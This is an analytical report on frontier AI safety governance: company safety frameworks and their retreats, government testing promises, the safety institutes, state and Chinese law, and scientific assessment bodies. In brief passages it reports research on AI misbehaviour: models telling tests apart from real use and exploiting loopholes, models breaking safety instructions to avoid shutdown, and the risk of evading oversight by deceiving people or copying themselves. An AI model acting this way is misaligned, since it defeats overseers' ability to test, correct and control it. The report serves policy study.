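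Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores are low, but the standard is deliberately high, because the older industries had decades to develop their methods. It is more useful to compare the scores with what AI companies have already written. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the twelve under each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

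Some companies have made promises that outsiders could easily check. Naver, for instance, schedules evaluations of its models every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Most frameworks also set out fairly clearly how the company decides whether to release a model.

The companies' safety commitments are weakest where they would constrain the companies' own decisions. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the participation of its safety advisory group. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

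These scores come closer to measuring quality than those of Wang and colleagues, but only the quality of the written policy. Stelling and colleagues checked whether policies contained commitments and could not judge how well the processes behind them worked. A company can get credit for thresholds that are far too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It can also ignore its own policy. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can check the published reasons for each score.

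### Grades in 2026

The newest grades, from July 2026, cover conduct as well as written policy. A panel of seven experts, including Russell, graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four companies' grades, including OpenAI's, had fallen since December 2025, and only Meta's had risen. The two sets of grades are not fully comparable, because the institute had added indicators on military use and safety incidents.

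| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | Written framework, 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | None published | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F | F |
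| Source | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute |

Among the companies shown, OpenAI and Anthropic rank in the top two in all three assessments. The assessments use different scales and evidence, so it is less likely that one team's method explains the ranking. Because the institute is a campaign group, it may choose stricter standards than others would, but the panel does the grading.

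Even these grades depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire in 2026. In 2025, the institute recorded xAI's own description of its framework as substantially implemented. The following year, xAI did not answer, and the institute listed implementation as still in progress, though the company's conduct may not have changed. The *Second key update* (2025), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the international scientific report on AI safety, also found that implementation of the frameworks could be mixed.

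### How companies rewrote their frameworks

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, replacing the version that had come first in Stelling and colleagues' study. In the new version, the company retreated from an earlier commitment to pause, and the Future of Life Institute has urged it to reverse the change. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the expert panel thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

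Some of the new conditions depend on what competitors do. The argument for them is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the danger arrives anyway and the careful company loses influence over how the technology develops. This argument is serious, and strongest when a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. But companies knew they had competitors when they made the Seoul promises in 2024, and clause IV contains no condition about competitors.

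Conditions of this kind can also lower standards without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose two companies each have a policy of relaxing a safeguard if the other has released a similar model without it. If one releases such a model, or appears to, the other may follow, and the first can then cite its rival's release to justify relaxing its safeguards further. Stelling and colleagues warn of this collective weakening, since several of the frameworks they studied already measured risk relative to competitors.

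In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all three would act only if leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. They did not say what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

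xAI's revision shows why the order of events matters. The draft framework that it published around the Paris summit contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for cyber-attacks, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them. xAI may have had a technical reason for removing them. But a threshold has little value if a company can remove it just after a model has crossed it.

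Some revisions have strengthened the frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its policy to cover manipulation, models that pursue goals of their own, and its own internal use of models. Anthropic's policy commits it to third-party audits. Meta has promised to publish a description of how it intends each frontier model to behave. The frameworks have generally become fuller as legal deadlines approached, although the promise to stop has weakened.

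Companies also need to be able to correct bad policies, and some thresholds written in 2023 probably look strange now. The Seoul commitments require companies to explain their changes publicly, but Stelling and colleagues found revisions without a clear justification. A public log showing the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each change would make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a company had corrected its policy or weakened it.

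### Testing the case for voluntary promises

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to their speed. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, and nine more companies wrote their first within about ten months of the summit. Most of that work came well before August 2025, when the EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect. This is the best evidence that the Seoul promises changed what companies did, although some were no doubt also preparing for the law. However, the median score of 18 per cent suggests that many of the documents contained little.

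In 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, was too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. The Seoul promises were meant to encourage this kind of restraint, but the decision is limited evidence that they work, because a company might restrict such a model to avoid lawsuits or a public scandal even without having signed them.

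Voluntary promises can also cover companies in several countries more easily than a national law can. The Seoul signatories come from North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia, and a treaty among their governments would have taken years to negotiate. However, nine of the eleven American signatories had published the promised framework by March 2025, compared with only three of the nine from other countries. No Chinese signatory had published one. American companies may face more pressure from journalists, researchers and their own staff, in which case voluntary promises are effective only where companies face such scrutiny.

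Another advantage of company promises is that they can survive a change of president. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but no one cancelled the promises that companies had made to Biden's White House. However, a promise may survive only because nobody is enforcing it, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company seem to be acting when it has changed nothing.

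The strongest argument for voluntary promises is that lawmakers can base rules on them. Companies try different methods, outsiders compare them, and a legislature can then require the ones that work. This has already happened to some extent, as the EU and California now have rules built around safety frameworks. That is a better outcome than critics of the Seoul summit had reason to expect.

But the draft's usefulness depends on how the law treats it. California can fine a large developer up to a million dollars each time it violates the developer's own framework. A company that has promised to test its models every three months could be fined for missing a test, while one that has promised to test them "as appropriate" would face much less risk of a fine. Unless the law also sets minimum contents for these frameworks, it will give companies a reason to remove the promises that outsiders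 can check.

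## What governments promised and what they did

Full *oversight* means that a public body can see what a company does, judge it against a standard, and make the company change what it does. A state that can fine a company for breaking the company's own safety framework has some oversight. It also needs to see what the company is doing, because otherwise it will often not know when a fine is warranted. A government that can observe a company but not penalize it has to rely on the company to take its advice.

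*Testing by invitation* is much weaker because the company decides which model to show, when to show it and how much access to give, and it can release the model whatever the testers find. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with car safety, where the American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the results with the public and sets national standards.

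Governments can test a public model without the company's permission. In 2025, for example, the American institute evaluated downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But tests done after a release come too late to prevent it. If a model runs only on the company's computers, the public version's safeguards also restrict testers, so they may not learn what the model could do for someone who got around them. Unless a law requires companies to give earlier and deeper access, governments depend on them to grant it voluntarily.

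At Bletchley, Rishi Sunak said governments shouldn't rely on companies "to mark their own homework", according to the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The plan he announced gave governments a role in testing but no power to require it. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned in the same press release that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability.

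### Four promises

Governments made four main promises at Bletchley and Seoul: to ensure that outsiders test frontier models, to build their own capacity for testing, to share what they learn, and to develop common thresholds for severe risk.

Governments partly kept their promise on testing. In late 2024, the British and American institutes published the results of joint tests they had run on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. This was progress since Bletchley, but nothing obliged Anthropic or OpenAI to take part, or other developers to follow them.

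Governments have also built public testing capacity, though very unevenly. The American centre receives 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Canada gave its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and France founded one ten days before it hosted the Paris summit, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American centre, launched a separate platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data should make it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

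The promise to share results is harder to assess. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of institutes. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) says that cooperation might include exchanging information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate", and monitoring incidents. They formed the network, and it has published a best-practice document on evaluation methods. That document does not show whether members exchange results on particular models, though they may do so in private.

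The network also leaves out many of the countries that most need such results. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Chile, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda joined the Seoul ministers' statement but are not on the list.

### The missing thresholds

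The most ambitious of the four promises was the Seoul ministers' plan to propose common thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. They began that work in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which named two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The statement also listed factors to consider besides a model's abilities, including its safeguards, its likely misuses and how many people it reaches. For example, a model that could help a novice make a pathogen is a severe risk if anyone can download it, but a much smaller one if only a few vetted laboratories can use it. A common threshold would therefore have to specify both a model's abilities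 and the conditions under which people can use it.

Governments dropped their promise to set shared thresholds. They agreed none by the deadline, and the New Delhi summit did not revive the idea. Ministers can use their cautious wording as an excuse, but Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had told the public plainly that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe", as the UK government reported.

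Agreeing on a common threshold was difficult, and politics made it harder. France had chosen other themes for its summit, and a new American president took office three weeks before it opened. But without a common threshold, outsiders have no official standard to compare with each company's own limits.

| Promise | Summit | Result by late 2026 | Main evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See that outsiders test frontier models before and after release | Bletchley | Partly kept | Governments tested some models before release, with the makers' consent | UK government |
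| Build public capacity for testing | Bletchley | Kept in Britain, partly kept elsewhere | The American centre has about an eighth of the British budget | ABC News |
| Share results and methods | Bletchley and Seoul | Partly kept | Ten network members published joint guidance on methods | AI Security Institute |
| Develop shared thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Seoul | Dropped | The Paris statement did not mention them | AI Seoul Summit; Prime Minister of Canada |

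### How the safety institutes work

Most AI safety institutes test models only when developers agree. The British institute is part of the government's technology department, and no statute lets it demand a model from a company. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department and relies on agreements with developers. The EU's AI Office is the main exception in the network, because it also enforces the AI Act.

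Ritchie and colleagues write that the British government set up an institute to monitor the risks but, unlike the EU, chose not to regulate how companies develop frontier models. They propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development that would work from broad principles rather than detailed rules.

If an institute has no legal powers, a government can set it up without waiting for parliament, and companies may show it more because it cannot punish them. But companies can stop cooperating at any time, and they are most likely to do so when the results would embarrass them.

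The institutes also decide how much to tell the public. The British institute publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American centre used to publish safety assessments of certain AI systems but suddenly stopped, and in August 2026 Congress began to ask why. ABC News reports that the government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to run the centre as well.

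### What the new names changed

All three bodies have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute narrowed its research when it changed its name, but its legal powers stayed the same.

In 2026, the American centre changed its name for a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows President Donald Trump's instruction that agencies should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

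A change in who supervises the centre may matter more than either name. Two former officials said that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry. Others expect that closeness to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but outsiders cannot compare the centre's findings with the White House's response while the centre publishes nothing.

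The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator after a meeting in San Diego. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) described a "re-focus" on testing and evaluation methods.

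This focus is useful because governments cannot compare results if each measures differently. Kenya's membership helps a little with the network's shortage of poorer countries. But even with a better measurement of how much a model helps someone who wants to poison people, governments would still have to decide how much help is too much. The Seoul ministers intended their thresholds to answer that question, and the network has not taken it up.

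### Where law has replaced promise

Some governments now use laws instead of relying on companies' consent. California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and China has regulated public AI services since 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the three.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In it, the developer must explain how it tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping the developer's control, and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold for such abilities.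 Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Measure | Main duties | Enforcer | Penalty | Source for the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | State attorney general | Up to 1 million dollars per violation | Zhang and colleagues |
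| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones | Zhang and colleagues |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Register models and pass a security assessment before public release | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | Zhang and colleagues |

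The American fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that just meets the state's revenue threshold, and a tiny fraction of that for the largest developers. The duty to report may have more effect, because it gives officials information they previously had to ask companies to volunteer.

California has only part of what oversight requires under the definition above. The state can see some of what a developer does and can punish the developer, but the developer writes most of the standard it must meet. Neither American law requires an official test or a licence before release.

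China's regulators have more power before a service launches. Under the Interim Measures, providers whose models could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register them and pass a security assessment before launching. A recommended national standard sets out 31 categories of risk and specific criteria for passing. The Cyberspace Administration can therefore keep a service off the market, which no American state can do under these two laws.

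However, the Chinese assessment mostly concerns other dangers. Providers must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security, and that measures against catastrophe remain underdeveloped. The official AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control but is not binding.

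Chinese institutions have begun to test for some of these dangers anyway. A government-affiliated academy examined 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk, partly because of how often they helped non-experts produce complete attack code. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised through a state-backed industry alliance to assess their models before release. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require both tests for catastrophic risk and safety frameworks like those in California.

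### The American federal position

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI in late 2026. Trump's main measure was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which he signed on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a secret set of tests for models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers.

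Under the scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose together which partners will get early access, aiming to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

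This part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so the government has no power under the order to delay a model's release, even if it finds the model dangerous. The tests cover only hacking, so the order sets no threshold for the biological and chemical dangers that concerned the ministers at Seoul. Other countries cannot adopt the American threshold because it is secret.

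The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary scheme was ready but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It had still not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise prepare for them, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who takes part and what happens after a bad result.

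On 29 September, Trump signed a second voluntary agreement at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company will set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and form a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

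Outside auditors would improve on the Seoul commitments, which let companies decide whether to involve outsiders. But each company chooses and presumably pays its auditor, who reports to the company's own board. By early November, the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were complying. The accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", and doing so could turn the steps into real oversight.

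Congress has been slow to pass such a law. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late September, Congress seemed able to pass only one AI measure before the midterm elections, a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

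Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to survive the November elections but thinks a federal standard could follow. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing equivalent duties, it would remove the country's main enforceable rules on catastrophic risk.

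### The state's own interest in the models

Governments also invest in AI, buy it and use it to compete with other countries. The Straits Times reported that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres on the day he signed the safety accord, and that he had recently launched an AI tool for the government. In his June order, Trump promised to increase America's "global AI dominance" and to help federal agencies, rural hospitals and local utilities obtain AI security tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

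Other governments mix their aims as Trump does. In the same statement as their thresholds, the Seoul ministers promised to promote AI in public services, manufacturing and finance. Ritchie and colleagues say that the British government has to balance economic growth and better public services against the risks. China's rules make loyalty to the state's values part of the safety assessment, so a model can fail for political reasons unrelated to users' safety.

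A government with a stake in a model can avoid looking for a danger, keep a bad result secret, or decide that a rival country's progress makes delay too risky, all without falsifying a test. Its stake may also lead it to favour stricter control. For example, the NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, and a model that is good at finding software flaws would help with both. Developers are asked to hand over covered models early, so the agency has a reason to set the threshold for coverage low. It is therefore not a neutral judge of where the threshold should be, even though a low one might make the country safer.

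The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres review the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the government, and several work mainly for the military. The proposal would therefore deal better with technical mistakes than with the government's own conflict of interest.

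The usual reply to concerns about governments' conflicting interests is that only states can compel companies to act. A university or charity can criticise a company, but it cannot enter the company's offices, fine it or order it to withdraw a product. If governments stepped back, developers would again be the only judges of their own models, and they have a more direct financial interest than governments do. Public ownership and purchasing can even help, since a government that buys a model can demand tests as a condition of the contract.

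This reply is a convincing case for giving the power to a state, but not for leaving it with the officials who promote the industry. The United States had the same problem with nuclear power, which its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. A similar split for AI would put testing in an agency with its own budget, a director whom the president could not easily dismiss, and a duty to publish its findings except where they would help an attacker. The American centre currently has none of these protections. The British institute has more money and publishes more, but it still belongs to the department responsible for growing the technology industry.

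## What scientists are asked to do and how independent they are

Governments and companies both have a stake in the results of safety tests, so people often look to scientists for a neutral judgement. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the Bletchley roundtable where participants left the burden of proof with the companies and asked scientists to design the tests. According to the UK government's summary, participants also noted that very few people designed or evaluated AI systems, and they wanted scientists to work "hand in glove with policymakers". Working this closely can help ministers understand test results, but it puts scientists' independence at risk when a minister would prefer a different result.

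Scientists can have three different tasks in AI safety. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. To *design the test*, researchers choose a laboratory exercise, decide which amateurs work with the model and which without it, and settle in advance what result would count as a warning. To *assess the evidence*, they read this study alongside all the others and judge how much it proves. To *recommend policy*, they advise the company on what to do, such as selling the model only to vetted laboratories.

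Scientists who design tests need access to the model, and those who assess the evidence need protection from pressure to soften their conclusions. Recommending policy involves deciding whose benefits justify whose risks, and scientists have no special authority on that question. Governments have kept assessment separate from recommendation, at least formally. Two international bodies now assess the evidence on AI, and neither has a mandate to recommend policy.

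### The International AI Safety Report

Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio chairs the report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley. Under the mandate in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain provides the secretariat, and the writers summarise existing research without making policy or regulatory recommendations.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition and the latest, came out in February 2026 and describes how it was produced. Bengio leads a team of more than 30 writers. They show early drafts to outside specialists, then send a full draft to an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers use the comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the text, so governments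 cannot remove a sentence. Their nominees give technical feedback only.

A nominee can be a working scientist. Australia's was Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Nominees came from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The list includes China but not the United States, which had supported the project at Bletchley.

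The 18 industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They can correct mistakes about systems that outsiders know only in part, but they could also press for gentler wording. The 30 civil society reviewers included NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, so the reviewer labels are somewhat loose.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The first, published in January 2025, also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope partly to avoid repeating the work of the new UN body. They also publish shorter updates between editions. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes one on technical safeguards.

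### The UN's scientific panel

The UN body has a broader remit and a more political appointment process. Under the General Assembly's resolution, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 experts, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest and keep the disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish them.

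The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. More than 2,600 people applied to join, and three UN bodies reviewed the applications, the Inquirer reported. In February 2026, the United States demanded a vote on appointing the members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the result as 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United States also complained that the selection was not transparent. Two Americans still sit on the panel, because members serve in a personal capacity.

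Ukraine abstained, objecting that the Russian nominee appeared to have close links to state institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, as co-chairs and first met in March. They had about three months to write their first report, which they did in one three-day meeting and more than 60 online sessions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains that its members had full discretion over the content and reached "broad consensus", so no member has to endorse every point. They have promised not to take instructions from any government. They may consult outside experts informally, and the co-chairs hear governments' views at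 the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution includes no step for governments to approve the text. Staff from the UN University helped draft the report and answered to the panel on matters of substance.

The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and may not deal with military AI. Its members came close to prescribing policy when they called a UN-based platform for talks between developers, states and scientists "one promising option" and wrote that a Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General had proposed, "may help". These suggestions are mild, but they are recommendations of a sort, and both would give more work to the UN, which appointed the panel.

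### What the two reports found about safeguards

Both groups concluded that safeguards are falling behind. The UN's page for the July 2026 *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes this as the report's central warning. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar summary of the conclusion of Bengio's February report.

Bengio and colleagues found that pre-release tests had become less reliable because models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Most efforts to manage such risks were still voluntary.

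The UN panel found similar problems with tests. It added that nobody can guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will follow their instructions. In laboratory studies, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also noted that safeguards are weak in less-used languages. Once developers release a model's weights, they can do almost nothing to stop others from removing its safeguards.

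The panel's most important finding for the division of labour is that safety evaluations are "designed largely by the companies being evaluated". Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which are assessed independently. In principle, companies still have to prove that their systems are safe, but they also largely decide what counts as proof. Scientists outside the companies have therefore not taken over the job that the Bletchley roundtable gave them.

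The two reports have separate mandates, but overlapping membership makes them less independent of each other. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the UN panel behind the other, and two senior advisers to his report, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the panel. Agreement between the reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no members in common, although the other 37 panel members could have objected.

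Annual reports also age quickly. The UN panel reported a best score of 45 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. Four months later, Anthropic reported 74 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model using tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The panel plans thematic briefs between its annual reports, and its next full report is due for the UN Global Dialogue in May 2027.

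### How the climate panel differs

Many people compare these bodies with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's environment and weather agencies founded in 1988. The IPCC also avoids policy prescriptions, but it gives governments a much larger role. Its scientists write a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from the member governments must then agree on every line of the summary. The scientists attend and can reject changes that contradict the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole rather than line by line.

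| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of authors | Britain chose the chair, who leads the writing team | The General Assembly appoints members from the Secretary-General's list | An elected bureau selects from names that governments and observer organisations put forward |
| Comments on drafts | Specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Outside experts, if the panel consults them | Experts and governments, in several rounds |
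| Governments' power over the text | None | None | Line-by-line approval of the summary |
| Usual interval | About a year | A year | Five to eight years for a full assessment |
| Source | Bengio and colleagues | UN General Assembly | IPCC procedures |

Governments can remove a lot from a scientific report's summary when they approve it line by line. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 report, complained in an open letter that governments had cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. Delegates had objected to anything that might embarrass their country in climate negotiations. The chapter itself remained, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

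In return, governments find it harder to dismiss a sentence they have approved, though this benefit is not reliable. In 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier. They would only "note" it, the same word the Seoul ministers later used for Bengio's interim report.

The AI bodies are probably right not to require line-by-line approval. Getting delegates to agree on every sentence would take too long for a subject that changes this fast. It would also give a government whose own companies build the models a veto over how their risks are described. A better IPCC practice to copy is publishing reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. Readers could then see whether a government or a company had asked for a softer conclusion and how the writers responded.

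### Four conditions of independence

To be independent, scientists need freedom from government edits, access to what they are judging, funding that does not depend on their conclusions, and an appointment process that does not favour one side.

Bengio's writers and the UN panel are both weakest on access to information. Their mandates limit them to existing research, and neither can demand a model or an unpublished test result. If a company discovers something alarming and keeps it private, both will miss it, however independent they are.

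University researchers have the same difficulty with the most advanced models. They can download an open model and study every part of it, but they usually reach a closed one through the same interface as paying customers. The UN panel gives the example of a *classifier*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether the model is being honest. Researchers can train one, but using it on a closed model requires much deeper access than customers get. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) adds that companies' terms of use can discourage even ordinary safety research, because researchers who try to break a model's safeguards may lose their accounts.

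Governments can restrict access too. The United States asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, but had dropped the request by October 2026 (Linford 2026, *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*). The institute supplies nine of the 14 people in the secretariat of Bengio's report.

Funding looks more independent, at least of companies. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes Bengio's report as funded by Britain. The UN panel lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. None of them is an AI developer, although companies may donate too. Both arrangements depend on a few donors, who could end them by declining to pay. Britain also has an interest in how the report judges government testing, since Britain's own institute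 does so much of that testing.

Many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed pointed out that university scientists depend more directly on the industry for research money and computing power. A professor with a permanent post can publish a finding that an AI company dislikes and keep her salary, but she may still hesitate if her students' next project runs on computers the company lends her.

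Many parties help appoint the UN panel, which makes it hard for one government or company to fill it with allies, whereas Britain alone chose the chair of the other report. But the UN's method is more exposed to diplomacy, as the Ukrainian objection shows. The United Nations (2026) also exaggerated when it described the members as independent of any government, company or institution. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says some of them come from government and the private sector. Members promise to serve in a personal capacity, but they can still have a salary or shares, so the UN should publish the conflict-of-interest disclosures it already collects. Universities' appointments are more independent because academics usually choose their own colleagues.

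Both bodies are strongest in their freedom to publish, but governments keep some control by other means. They kept military AI out of the UN panel's mandate, so the panel left out military-related malicious uses of chemical and biological technology. The General Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms during a review in its 2027–28 session, and members who want the panel to continue may avoid offending too many states just before then. University researchers can publish what they find in public models, but a company that gives them special access can ask to see the paper first.

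Finlay, who leads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, proposes linking the UN panel to the international network of government testing institutes. This would help the panel compare methods and might give it more recent results. It would not solve the problem of access, because most of the institutes also need developers' consent.

### Scientists inside the companies

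The people with the best access to AI models work for the developers. They can examine a model during training, remove its safeguards to see how it behaves, and change it to find out whether a danger disappears. They also supply much of the evidence that the independent bodies assess. For instance, Bengio and colleagues relied on companies' own security analyses to show that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber-attacks.

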